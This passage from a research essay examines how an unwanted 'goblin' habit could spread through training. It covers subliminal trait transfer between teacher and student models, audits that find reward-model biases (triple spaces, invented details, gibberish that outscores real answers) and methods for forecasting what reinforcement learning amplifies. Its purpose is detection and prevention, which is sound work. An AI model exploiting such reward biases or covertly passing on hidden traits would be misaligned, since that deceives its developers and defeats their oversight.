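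This transfer normally requires the teacher and student to share a base model. The teacher's preference for owls slightly changes its internal activity, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. If the student starts with the same weights, training on those numbers can push it towards the same internal changes, including the ones that favour owls. In a model with different weights, the same numbers have no particular connection to owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested this by training a Qwen student on numbers from an OLMo teacher. The training did not make the student mention cats, dogs or tigers more often, whichever of them the teacher favoured.

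The effect also occurs when the training data is sentences rather than numbers. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences. They removed paraphrases that contained related keywords or changed the meaning, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on the rest. Compared with training on paraphrases from a neutral model, this raised the fine-tuned copy's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1. The effects for elephants and wolves were only two or three points, and the effect for owls could have been chance. The preference for dolphins rose almost as much, by 18.1 points, when every sentence in the training data insulted dolphins.

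A hidden preference can persist through several generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model to love owls, then trained a chain of ten students from each copy. Each student started as a fresh copy of the original model and was trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers mentioned owls every time, the first students 55.6% of the time and the tenth students 21.1%. The traits in Roe and colleagues' experiments often weakened too. The researchers chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so these rates may not be typical.

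There is serious doubt about whether this matters for ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect in Qwen only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. It disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended heavily on the prompt. One student trained under a ChatGPT system prompt named wolves in 97.9% of answers with that prompt but only 13.0% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models when the teacher got its preference from a prompt.

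Some of the strongest results, including those of Gisler and colleagues, come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI has not disclosed. The results for Qwen therefore don't establish whether hidden transfer would occur in the full training of a GPT model.

### What a word filter misses

Filtering out "goblin" should still help, because a model learns the habit much more directly by imitating answers that mention goblins than by imitating numbers. A more ordinary weakness of the filter is that, if the earlier model tends to mention scruffy creatures in general, the next model can still imitate its answers about gnomes and badgers.

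If the two models share a base, the teacher may also pass a preference to the student through data that doesn't visibly express it. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), animal preferences passed through eight kinds of training data even after researchers had filtered the data with both keyword rules and GPT-4.1. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can also pick up traits similar to its teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait. Its examples are favourite colours, but a teacher with a preference for goblins might conceivably pass on a preference for gremlins.

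Choosing the data by its source avoids both problems. A developer could generate the examples with a checkpoint from before the goblin habit spread, instead of cleaning up the output of a model that already has it. Gisler and colleagues similarly recommend recording which model wrote the data and testing that model for unwanted traits.

To test whether a filter is good enough, a developer could fine-tune two copies of the same starting model, one on filtered answers from the goblin-prone model and the other on equally filtered answers from the earlier checkpoint. If the first copy mentioned more creatures, the filter would have missed something. The developer would have to test both copies under several system prompts, because a single prompt can hide the difference. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, their tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but the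 students' internal activity still showed a trace of the teachers' preference.

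## Finding a reward's hidden preferences before training

Filters, penalties and inoculation prompts all require knowing the unwanted word in advance. To find it before training, a developer can query the reward as often as the budget allows. The most direct method is to sample many answers from the starting model, score them, and calculate the uplift of every word that appears. With enough answers, this would reveal any real preference for goblins.

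### The cost of checking every word

Suppose the developer tests 50,000 words. At the usual 5% significance level, about 2,500 of them would seem to affect the score by chance alone. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the significance level for each word to one in a million. A word's measured uplift then has to be at least about 4.9 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

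It is easiest to measure the uplift u in standard deviations of the scores for the same prompt. The average score of n answers that contain the word then has a standard error of about 1/√n. The other answers are so numerous that the error in their average hardly matters. The word has an even chance of passing when u√n = 4.9, which gives

n = (4.9/u)²

For an uplift of 0.2, n is about 600. If the word appears in one answer in 1,000, collecting 600 examples takes about 600,000 rollouts.

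| Share of answers with the word | Rollouts for an uplift of 0.1 | Rollouts for an uplift of 0.2 | Rollouts for an uplift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 240,000 | 60,000 | 9,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 million | 600,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 24 million | 6 million | 960,000 |

An 80% chance of detection, instead of an even one, takes about 37% more.

Searching a whole vocabulary of 50,000 words takes only six times as many rollouts as testing one word, because each rollout provides data on every word it contains. So many rollouts are needed mainly because the word being sought may be rare. A developer who suspected "goblin" from the start, and tested nothing else, would still need about 96,000 rollouts if the word appeared in one of every 1,000.

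Testing related words together reduces the number of rollouts needed. If six creature words each appear in one answer in 1,000 and have the same uplift, the developer can count them as a single feature. With 1,000 such groups in place of 50,000 words, detecting an uplift of 0.2 takes about 69,000 rollouts. But someone has to choose the groups, and a group that mixes rewarded and unrewarded words has a weaker uplift than the rewarded words alone.

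For reinforcement learning, 600,000 rollouts is not an enormous number. Shao and colleagues' runs with random rewards generated 1,024 rollouts per round, so they would have produced that many in 586 rounds. But a developer who waits to collect the evidence during training gives the habit time to grow.

The results would also be hard to interpret. A reward for playfulness should produce a positive uplift for hundreds of words that tend to appear in jokes. "Goblin" would be one of them, and its uplift alone wouldn't show that it would become a tic.

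### Edited pairs

If a developer already suspects a word, adding it to existing answers takes far fewer samples than waiting for it to appear. The developer takes ordinary answers, writes a second version of each that mentions a goblin, and scores both. Every pair then contains the word, and comparing the two scores largely cancels out the effect of the rest of the answer. Suppose the difference in score between the two versions has half the standard deviation of ordinary scores. An uplift of 0.2 then has an even chance of passing a single test with 24 pairs, whereas waiting for the word to appear would take 96,000 rollouts.

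The saving depends on a good guess about which words to test, because each pair tests only one word. Checking all 50,000 words would take about 150 pairs per word, or 7.5 million pairs, and most of the edits would make no sense. Checking a shortlist of 100 words would take about 76 pairs per word, or 7,600 in all.

Edited pairs would also miss a hitchhiking word, which can spread during training without affecting the score itself.

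### Having a language model make the guesses

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to guess which features a reward model favors. The method needs only a set of prompts and access to the reward model's scores. The researchers sample answers from six open models, then show the language model several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score. It proposes features that distinguish the high-scoring answers. To encourage it to look for faults, the researchers reverse the scores, so that the answers the reward model favored appear to have scored badly.

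They then test each proposed feature by comparing answers with and without it. A rewriting model adds the feature to an answer and changes as little else as possible, and the average change in score measures the reward model's preference for the feature. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chooses between the two versions. A feature counts as a bias only if the reward model scores it higher on average and Claude chooses it less than half the time. The researchers keep the most promising features, ask a language model for variations on them, and repeat for five rounds.

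They applied this method to Skywork-V2-8B, then the top-ranked reward model on the RewardBench 2 test, across 20 topics, from Python debugging to conspiracy theories. Seven topics yielded 17 candidates in total, and 10 of these passed a final test on new prompts with rewrites by models from three different developers.

The strangest result was that the reward model preferred triple spaces between words in answers to questions about politics. A typing error in one sampled answer led the language model to propose spelling mistakes as a feature. The reward model scored spelling mistakes 0.40 points lower and repeated words lower still, but a further variation, extra spacing between words, raised the score by 0.91 points. Triple spacing raised it by 0.41 points, although Claude chose the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

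Another preference was for invented evidence. When users asked about events that had never happened, the method suggested that the reward model favoured quotations attributed to named officials. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference and tested answers with specific made-up details about the event. The reward model scored these 2.52 points higher on average, while Claude preferred them only 15.6% of the time. The first description was accurate but too narrow. Similarly, the method could easily report a preference for "goblin" when the reward favours scruffy creatures in general.

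To find out what the method misses, the researchers planted biases in the reward. They added a bonus for answers that opened with a word like "Sure", used section headers or contained lists, and added random noise to imitate everything else that affects the reward. They then checked whether the first step proposed the right feature. It could do so even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Success depended heavily on how many of the sampled answers had the feature, and was most likely when many had it and many didn't. Each condition had only ten trials, so the success rates are uncertain.

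The success under heavy noise is only limited evidence that the method can find hidden preferences. If the scores contain almost no information about the bonus, the language model must be finding the feature some other way, perhaps because openings like "Sure" are an obvious thing to mention. That would not help it find a preference for goblins. The test also covered only the first step, so it doesn't show how often the whole process would find a planted bias. Later rounds can find features that no sampled answer contains, as happened with triple spaces, but that discovery began with a lucky typing error.

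The preferences an audit finds also depend on the prompts it uses. Across a broad mixture of prompts, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only bold text out of seven kinds of formatting, but on requests for how-to guides it also strongly favoured lists. An audit of OpenAI's Nerdy reward on ordinary prompts could therefore miss a preference that appears only in playful answers.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary

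A search can test every possible answer if the answers are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. Models based on Gemma have about 256,000 tokens and those based on Llama 3 about 128,000, so computing the full ranking takes little compute.

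The closest parallel to a preference for goblins in the research on reward models is the high score that a small model based on Gemma gave to "sonder", which ranked close behind "love". The writer John Koenig coined the word in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Few auditors would have thought to test it. It was also one of the few words that scored highly as an answer to both the best and the worst thing ever, which suggests that its score doesn't depend much on the question.

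The rankings also differ considerably between reward models. The researchers had ten reward models rank about 7,500 items from Wikipedia as candidates for the greatest thing, person or concept. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another "Gödel, Escher, Bach". An audit therefore has to test the reward that will be used in training, because a similar one may rank different items highest.

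A high score for a common word may mean little, because most of the reward models scored common English words higher. Positive words are more common than negative ones, which explains part of this. After adjusting for how positive each word was, Christian and colleagues still found a significant effect of frequency in eight of the ten models when they asked for the worst thing, but in only two when they asked for the best. A fair test would compare "goblin" with words that are about as common.

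A word's score as a complete answer may be a poor predictor of its effect in the middle of a paragraph. A developer interested in goblins could instead write a sentence such as "A memory leak is a little ___ living in your program", place it in a playful answer, and score the answer with each of 50,000 words in the gap. Doing this for 20 such sentences takes a million scores. Scoring a finished text is much quicker than generating one, because the reward model processes all the tokens at once while the policy generates them one by one. The developer would have to guess where the odd word would appear, but could look for the word itself by comparing the scores.

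### Describing a reward in general terms

Some methods aim to summarise everything a reward favours in readable form. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start from people's comparisons of pairs of answers, before anyone trains a reward model on them. They convert both answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each difference using a few features from a fixed set. The set has 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair.

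A language model describes what distinguishes the answers in five pairs where a feature is strongly active. The researchers discard descriptions that don't fit new pairs. They then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for answer length.

Applied to seven public datasets, the method gives summaries like these:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
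|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 points | 10% |
| Reddit | Witty joke instead of advice | +3 points | 11% |

Using the features to predict which answer wins gives about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance. In one dataset, some people had explained their choices, and 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random. Movva and colleagues also used these results to relabel the LMArena comparisons that had rewarded harmful answers over refusals, which raised a reward model's safety score by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

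Raters may have preferences that a dataset can't measure. If both answers in every pair mention goblins, or neither does, the comparisons can't show whether raters prefer answers that mention goblins. A developer can check for this before paying anyone to rate the answers.

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe an OpenAI method called ARGO, which summarises a trained reward model as a written rubric. A language model writes candidate rubrics, and a judge uses each one to choose between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then favours the rubrics that best reproduce the reward model's choices. The aim is to minimise the average of

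KL(P_RM, P_judge)

where P_RM is the probability that the reward model gives to the first answer being preferred, and P_judge is the probability from the judge with the rubric. If the reward model gives the first answer 70% and the judge gives it 90%, the divergence is 0.15.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models trained on the choices of two groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consisted of experts on OpenAI's policies. One of the best rubrics for Population A favoured concrete results, such as code or lists, even when they contained minor inaccuracies, and favoured accepting the user's premise. The rubric for Population B favoured direct answers and penalised invented details. The two groups had judged different prompts and answers, so the contrast does not reflect taste alone.

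For Population A, rubrics trained to match the reward model reached about 76% accuracy on new comparisons, while those trained directly on users' choices reached about 64%. The researchers suggest that the reward model smooths out the noise in people's choices. The comparison may also favour the first set of rubrics, because elsewhere in the post accuracy means agreement with the reward model, which those rubrics were trained to match.

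Both methods favour features that explain many choices, so they may miss a rare preference such as one for goblins. If one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, only one pair in 500 mentions one in just one of its two answers. A perfect description of the preference could then raise a rubric's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the search is unlikely to include it. The sparse autoencoder has a similar limit because, with 32 features and four active per pair, the average feature is active in one pair in eight. Increasing the number of features made them more redundant and harder to interpret.

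But training can make a rare word common, so a summary that explains nearly all of a reward's current choices may leave out the preference that later produces a tic.

### Learning from a run's checkpoints

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents *Obj-Disco*, a method that also describes a reward in words, but uses models saved at several points during training (checkpoints). It looks for prompts where its current description predicts the reward badly. A language model then reads the answers from successive checkpoints and proposes trends, such as longer answers. The method keeps the trend that best explains the part of the reward not yet explained, and repeats the process until it has a short list of weighted objectives.

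The researchers report that the method captures more than 90% of reward behaviour. To measure this, they trained a new model on the discovered objectives and divided its average score under the original reward by the score of a model trained directly on that reward. The figure therefore doesn't measure what share of the reward's preferences the method found. It can also overstate how much of the improvement the objectives reproduce, because the formula doesn't subtract the starting model's score. If the starting model scored 6, the model trained on the original reward scored 10 and the new model scored 9, the result would be 90%, even though the new model achieved only 75% of the gain. A model could also score well without reproducing a fixation on a particular word, such as "goblin".

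The method sometimes uncovers preferences nobody intended. In one test, Chen and colleagues trained a model on a reward for helpfulness and ran the analysis 34 times. It identified a misaligned objective, such as greater willingness to discuss illegal acts, in 58.8% of the runs. Using a hand-written list of 15 possible objectives did so in 44.1%, and asking a language model to read a sample of answers and propose all the objectives at once never did.

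The intermediate checkpoints appear to help. In a small comparison, the full method found misaligned behaviour in three of four trials, and a version that saw only the first and last models found it in one. But the developer has to train a model to get checkpoints. A short pilot run might provide enough of them to warn of a problem before the main run, though a word that starts out rare could still be too rare to notice when the pilot ends.

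### Why the highest-scoring text is a poor forecast

Searching for the text that a reward model scores highest could be a very misleading way to predict where training will lead, as *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows. Zhang, Huo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring text without requiring it to be readable. Against the same Skywork reward model that Wang and colleagues studied, their most successful search produced strings of unrelated fragments that scored 43.78 on average, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's answers. All 800 strings tested scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

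Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such text, because it reinforces only what the policy samples. Suppose one of these strings is 1,000 tokens long and the starting model gives each token a probability of one in ten, which is a high estimate for gibberish. The model would write that string once in 10^1000 attempts. With a KL penalty and β at 1 on this reward model's scale, a lead of 26 points would multiply the string's odds by about 10^11. With β at 0.1, the factor would be about 10^114. Both factors are far too small to offset the starting probability.

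Many strings of this kind are possible, so their combined probability is higher than that of any single string. But a policy that started producing gibberish would probably not find the high-scoring ones. Zhang and colleagues also scored random strings of tokens, which averaged −3.42, so training would normally discourage them. The score also doesn't always rise gradually over the course of a response. In one version of the experiment, the first 1,792 tokens of the responses scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers, and only the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. Training would therefore give a model that wrote part of such a response little encouragement to continue.

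The triple spaces, a milder case, appeared in 0.0% of the answers that Wang and colleagues sampled from ordinary models, as did four more of their 17 candidates. The researchers acknowledge that a policy may never learn a bias if the text that would exploit it is too far from what the policy writes. By contrast, OpenAI's models already used the word "goblin" now and then. A forecast therefore has to consider what the policy already writes as well as the reward's strongest preferences.

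### Which methods could have caught the goblins

Of these methods, counting uplift across all words seems the most likely to have caught the goblins in advance. It would have required rollouts written under the Nerdy prompt. If 1% of those rollouts mentioned a goblin and the uplift was 0.2, about 60,000 would have given an even chance of catching the preference. OpenAI has published neither figure, so the number needed could be much higher or lower. OpenAI eventually made a similar comparison of rollouts, but it already knew which words to look for.

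ARGO and the method of Movva and colleagues would more likely have shown that the reward favoured playful language, as intended. Obj-Disco might have detected the creatures once they were common in the later checkpoints, but by then it would have been too late to prevent them in that run.

Wang and colleagues' method might have proposed creature metaphors as a possible bias if the sampled answers contained a few. It could then have discarded them, because a feature counts as a bias only if the judge dislikes it. A single goblin joke may be charming, and a judge comparing two answers cannot see that thousands of others contain the same joke. Any test that looks for undesirable features in individual answers can miss a fixation, because the fault lies in how often the feature appears across all of a model's answers.

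A developer could avoid the problem by looking for preferences concentrated on particular words, as well as for bad preferences. The uplift count, or the sentence with a gap, would give a shortlist of words that the instructions never asked for. The developer could then use edited pairs to compare each word with close substitutes. If one creature consistently scored higher than its substitutes, that would be a warning, even if a judge enjoyed every joke.

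OpenAI staff had already noticed the words by November 2025, so they no longer needed to search for them. If the Nerdy reward was already in use then and its preference for those words was as large as 0.2 standard deviations, testing it on a few dozen edited pairs might have revealed the preference four months before GPT-5.4.

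## Forecasting what training will amplify

An audit can show that a reward favours a word, but a forecast must also account for the starting model, the prompts and the length of the run. The difficulty of forecasting depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

### Five grades of prediction

The table lists five things one might predict, roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Prediction | Example | What the forecaster needs to know |
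|---|---|---|
| Direction of a known feature | "Goblin" will become more common | Whether answers with the word tend to score higher |
| Family of concepts | Scruffy creatures will become more common | Which related words share an uplift |
| Exact word | "Goblin" will lead, ahead of "gnome" | Small differences between rivals in uplift and starting prevalence |
| Amount | Goblins will go from 1% of Nerdy answers to 10% | The size of the uplift, the speed and length of training, and any KL penalty |
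| Spread | Goblins will also become more common without the Nerdy prompt | How much the settings share inside the model, and what later models train on |

Correctly predicting the direction of a change is weak evidence that a method can predict which word will change, because a coin toss gets the direction right about half the time, while a random guess among 50,000 words is almost always wrong. The order of difficulty is only approximate, since someone who already suspects a particular word can estimate how much its use will grow without having to identify it among all the others.

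### Reflection's growth forecasts

Reflection tried to predict directions while training Beam, its open-weight model. Beam combines two separately trained models, and the forecasts concern the one that handles conversation, safety and instruction following. Other companies had reported that most behaviours relevant to safety are already present after supervised fine-tuning. Reflection agreed that the starting model gives a good indication of these behaviours, but found that reinforcement learning can greatly change how common they are.

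From a few dozen groups of scored rollouts from the starting model, the researchers measure a behaviour's prevalence, p, and its selective advantage, g, which is how many standard deviations the rollouts with the behaviour score above the alternatives. They put both into the growth equation given earlier for training without a penalty. The equation's learning constant, k, depends on the training recipe, and Reflection fitted it to one completed run and reused it for others. The equation implies that a behaviour grows if g is positive, shrinks if g is negative and stays about the same if g is close to zero.

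Reflection tested a version of the equation that predicts gains in reward. In this version, the reward rises in proportion to the spread of scores within a group until it reaches a ceiling, which is roughly the best the starting model could do with many attempts. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based on the ceiling alone.

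That is a substantial improvement, but the correlation would be just as high if every forecast were doubled. The runs also came from a single developer and probably shared many settings. More importantly for fixations, the test measured how much reward the models gained, and a model can gain the same reward through many different habits.

The evidence about habits is weaker. Reflection reports that the equation, with the same constant, predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards, and it plots some of the forecasts against what happened. It doesn't state the success rate, how many behaviours the equation was tried on, or whether they were chosen before the results were known, so readers can't tell whether the method usually works or whether the plotted forecasts were its best examples.

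Reflection also put the forecasts to practical use, choosing filters and reward changes to reduce two formatting habits, heavily templated answers and unnecessary Markdown. The plot shows a misbehaviour declining after a change of reward, as forecast, but most developers would expect a habit to decline once the reward discouraged it. Forecasting the growth of a habit that nobody had yet noticed would be more impressive.

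Reflection describes at least two verbal habits that it does not report forecasting. After training on tasks that required asking a simulated user for missing details, the model also asked needless questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection reduced this with two extra graders, one penalising unnecessary content and the other penalising answers that left out what the user wanted. In another part of training, the reward depended on an answer's confidence, which the judge inferred from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. The growth equation can't predict a habit that nobody measures, and it doesn't describe how a habit rewarded in one kind of task spreads to another.

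A few dozen groups are also too few to measure rare words. Suppose the developer scores 576 rollouts, in 36 groups of 16. A formatting habit found in 30% of answers would appear about 173 times, enough to measure g with a standard error of 0.09. A word found in 1% of answers would appear about six times, and the standard error would be roughly 0.42. If the word's true uplift were 0.2, the measurement would have the right sign only about two times in three. A word found in one answer in 1,000 would probably not appear.

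Predicting how much a word will grow requires much greater precision, because growth without a penalty accelerates. Suppose a word starts in 1% of answers and the equation forecasts 10% by the end of the run. The word will end at 50% if the true uplift is 14% higher than the measured one, and below 5% if it is 14% lower. Reducing the standard error to 14% of an uplift of 0.2 would take about 1,300 answers containing the word, or nearly 130,000 rollouts.

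A KL penalty makes the forecast less sensitive to changes in the uplift. If training with a penalty would raise the word's frequency from 1% to 10% at the optimum, a 14% larger uplift would raise it only to about 13%. Training without a penalty therefore makes the word's frequency somewhat harder to predict, as well as harder to control.

Measurements taken before reinforcement learning can also miss something that affects how fast a model learns. Reflection rewrote some of its fine-tuning examples to make the reasoning shorter and less formulaic. The model trained on the new examples started reinforcement learning with the same score as the earlier model, but improved much faster under an identical recipe. The growth equation could explain this if the new model's answers varied more in quality, but Reflection does not report whether they did.

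### Counting the chances to learn

A rewarded behaviour can fail to spread because it occurs too rarely for training to reinforce it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found a way to estimate this risk before training. They built small language models from scratch and trained them on text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The model earns a reward only if it gets past the chest in time, so it must learn to switch to the hammer after the key fails a few times.

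The researchers wrote the pretraining text themselves, which let them control how often the starting model switched. For each group of N attempts at a puzzle, they calculated the probability that at least one attempt would switch and succeed:

1 − (1 − q)^N

where q is the probability for a single attempt. Adding this up over the whole run gives the expected number of successful groups. Across 400 runs, half learned to switch when this number was about 35. Only one in ten did when it was about 10, and nine in ten when it was about 80.

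The total number of attempts was a much poorer guide. Suppose one puzzle in 20 requires the hammer, and the starting model solves those puzzles in 2% of attempts. A run with 102,400 attempts then has about 99 successful groups if each group contains 4 attempts, but only about 20 if each contains 256. In the experiments, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned to switch, compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

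The closest thing to a test of the forecast used a starting model that switched too rarely to learn within the normal budget. The researchers gave it four or eight times as much training, and 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, close to the predicted 15.1. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because, although the count can be calculated before training, the researchers fitted the curve that converts it into a probability to all 400 runs, apparently including these 20. In a further 910 runs with varied training recipes, the count was still the best predictor, but the number of successful groups a run needed depended on the recipe. A curve fitted to some recipes did not hold for lower learning rates or new model sizes.

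Individual runs were nearly all-or-nothing. In one set of 210 runs, the models learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle in 138 runs and for all nine in 53. A predicted average rise of 25 percentage points may therefore mean that one run in four learns the behaviour completely and the rest don't learn it at all.

Some failed runs made switching rarer. This often happened when the starting model seldom switched, because training kept rewarding use of the key, which usually worked. The growth equation doesn't account for this because it treats each behaviour separately, whereas in a real network, training on one behaviour can suppress another.

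A style reward differs from these puzzles because it gives every answer a score, so any group in which some answers mention goblins and others don't can change how often the model mentions them. With 10,000 groups of 16 rollouts, a word that initially appears in one answer in 1,000 would show up in about 159 groups, while a word that appears in one in 100,000 would show up in fewer than two. The puzzles' threshold of 35 can't be applied to words. Still, a developer could be fairly confident that training would not directly amplify the rarer word, though that word might become more common along with a related one.

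### Measuring the right prompts

Whether a model ever produces a behaviour depends on the prompts. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete successful answer and whether it can carry out each step when asked for it separately. To test this, Qu taught small models two operations on strings of digits but not how to combine them, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct combinations.

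Before this training, all three models could carry out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. After training, the two Qwen models still solved none, while Gemma succeeded in 47.6% of test attempts on average. Qu checked Gemma's logs and found that, before training, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

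Qu concludes that the measurement should use the prompts the model will train on. The sample size may also explain the miss. Six successes in 128,000 attempts is a rate of about 0.005%, and at that rate the 9,600 test attempts would contain no successes about 64% of the time. A developer should therefore hesitate to assume that a model never produces a behaviour.

Asking a model directly for a behaviour can also be misleading. Some of Qu's models almost never performed one of the operations when asked for it alone, but used it correctly inside longer solutions. Bowman's one-word questions to the GPT models had a similar weakness.

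The mix of prompts also affects what training does. Clay and colleagues trained models on random rewards with either 100 maths problems or 10,000 varied prompts. Training on the maths problems made a fine-tuned OLMo model's answers slightly less varied and lowered its score on a standard maths test from 86% to about 32%, but hardly changed its general knowledge. Training on the 10,000 prompts made its answers much more varied, and its performance collapsed in every area tested. A forecast based on different prompts from those used in training could therefore wrongly predict whether answers will become more or less varied.

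A mix of prompt types can make it easier to predict how often a habit will appear, if the forecaster knows which habit suits each type. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found this for methods of solving arithmetic problems. If a reward favours goblins only in playful answers, a developer could estimate the overall goblin rate by multiplying the share of playful prompts by the expected goblin rate on them.

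### Previewing a new reward

A developer can also try to approximate the whole trained model instead of forecasting one feature at a time. Hamidieh and colleagues' method, PoEM, does this using policies trained from the same starting model on other rewards. For each possible next token, it takes the starting model's log-probability and adds a weighted sum of the changes that those earlier training runs made to it. Suppose the starting model gives "goblin" a 1% chance, a policy trained to be playful gives it 4%, and the playful policy has a weight of one half. Halving the change in log-probability turns the fourfold increase into a twofold one, so the approximation gives "goblin" a chance of about 2%.

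To find the weights for a new reward, the researchers score a sample of answers with it. They then choose the weights that make the earlier policies' weighted changes in log-probability best match the scores, comparing only answers to the same prompt. The developer can sample from the resulting policy without any new training.

Many of the experiments used 20 rewards that a program can calculate from the text, such as readability, variety of vocabulary, amount of Markdown, and the shares of modal verbs, second-person pronouns and words ending in "-ly". The researchers combined these into 32 new rewards and compared each preview with a policy trained with GRPO on the combined reward.

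The median error in the predicted reward gain was 0.19 with the true weights of the combination and 0.28 with weights estimated from scored samples, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is as far off as the starting model. A second training run with a different random seed had a median error of 0.12, so the previews were good, though not quite as good as repeating the training. They were also closer to the trained policy than the starting model was for all 32 rewards, according to a measure based on the probabilities of its tokens.

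When the reward favoured correct, short answers to maths problems, the preview's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's, and its average answer length was within 15 tokens. Another test used policies trained on five small reward models from the Skywork family to predict the effect of training on a larger one. The preview was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was. This can happen because a second run has its own random variation, while combining several policies may average some of it out.

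New rewards that don't combine the old ones are harder to predict. The researchers calculated a coverage score for them, which is the share of the variation in a reward's scores that the earlier policies' changes can explain on new samples. They hid each of 50 trained policies in turn and predicted it from the others in its set. They generally trusted predictions with coverage above 0.3, but in one set every score was lower, so they trusted the upper half of that set. A prediction failed badly if it achieved less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. Three of the 23 trusted predictions failed badly, compared with 15 of the other 27.

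Coverage is a poor way to check for rare fixations. If goblins appear in 1% of answers and raise the score by 0.2 standard deviations, they account for only about 0.04% of the variation in scores. A preview could therefore have coverage of over 0.99 and miss the preference entirely. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that rare exploits could make a prediction fail without lowering coverage, and they have not tested whether PoEM can predict unintended effects. Nearly all their language experiments used a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and they kept the training prompts fixed.

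The 20 policies trained with GRPO varied along only about half as many directions as the rewards did. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that a starting model may have only a few tendencies that are easy to amplify. If that holds for larger models, habits that appeared in earlier training runs would be good guesses for what the next run will amplify, even under a different reward.

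### Persona vectors

Another approach uses the training answers to predict how fine-tuning will change a model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues compare a model's internal activity when it shows a trait, such as sycophancy, with its activity when it doesn't. This gives them a direction in the activity that corresponds to the trait. Before fine-tuning, they measure how far the training answers lie along this direction compared with the model's own answers to the same prompts. The trait tends to shift more after fine-tuning when this gap is larger.

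This comparison doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training answers, so the average difference starts at zero. The effect of training depends on which of those answers score well. A developer could instead multiply each rollout's position along the direction by its advantage and add up the results. A positive total would suggest that training will strengthen the trait.

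This in effect measures the uplift of a trait instead of a word. It might detect a preference for whimsical creatures even if each creature is too rare to test separately. But the developer still has to choose the trait, and a direction for whimsy probably wouldn't show whether goblins or gnomes will appear more often. The developer would also need to repeat the measurement as the policy changes.

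### The goblins in retrospect

In hindsight, the goblins seem easier to predict than they were. The table shows what OpenAI could plausibly have predicted about GPT-5.4 in November 2025, when it first measured the rise in creature words, assuming the Nerdy reward already existed.

| Prediction | Available evidence | Could OpenAI have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of "goblin" | The word was already rising, and OpenAI could have compared the scores of rollouts with and without it | Yes |
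| Family of concepts | "Gremlin" was rising too | Probably for fantasy creatures, but not for raccoons and pigeons |
| Exact word | "Goblin" had risen more than "gremlin" | As a reasonable guess, once the habit had appeared |
| Amount | OpenAI has published no uplift in points, learning constant or KL strength | Not from anything it has published |
| Spread | No published test of the habit under other prompts | Only that some spread was likely |

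The favourable entries depend on one safety researcher's lucky observation. Before GPT-5.1, a forecaster with only the Nerdy prompt could reasonably have predicted more playful imagery, and perhaps that a few images would dominate, but would have had no reason to expect goblins in particular.

The evidence on spread would have been confusing even with more tests. A developer relying on a small fine-tuning test like that of Zhao and colleagues would have wrongly predicted that the goblins would mostly stay in the Nerdy personality.

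A fairer test of any method would record its forecasts before a run and score them afterwards. Qu's protocol requires the forecaster to classify each task before seeing the results of training, though it gives no principled way to choose the thresholds. A forecast of fixations would have to include words expected to stay equally common as well as words expected to become more common. Otherwise, a developer could name hundreds of playful words and claim success when one of them became a tic.

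### Is the exact word unpredictable in principle?

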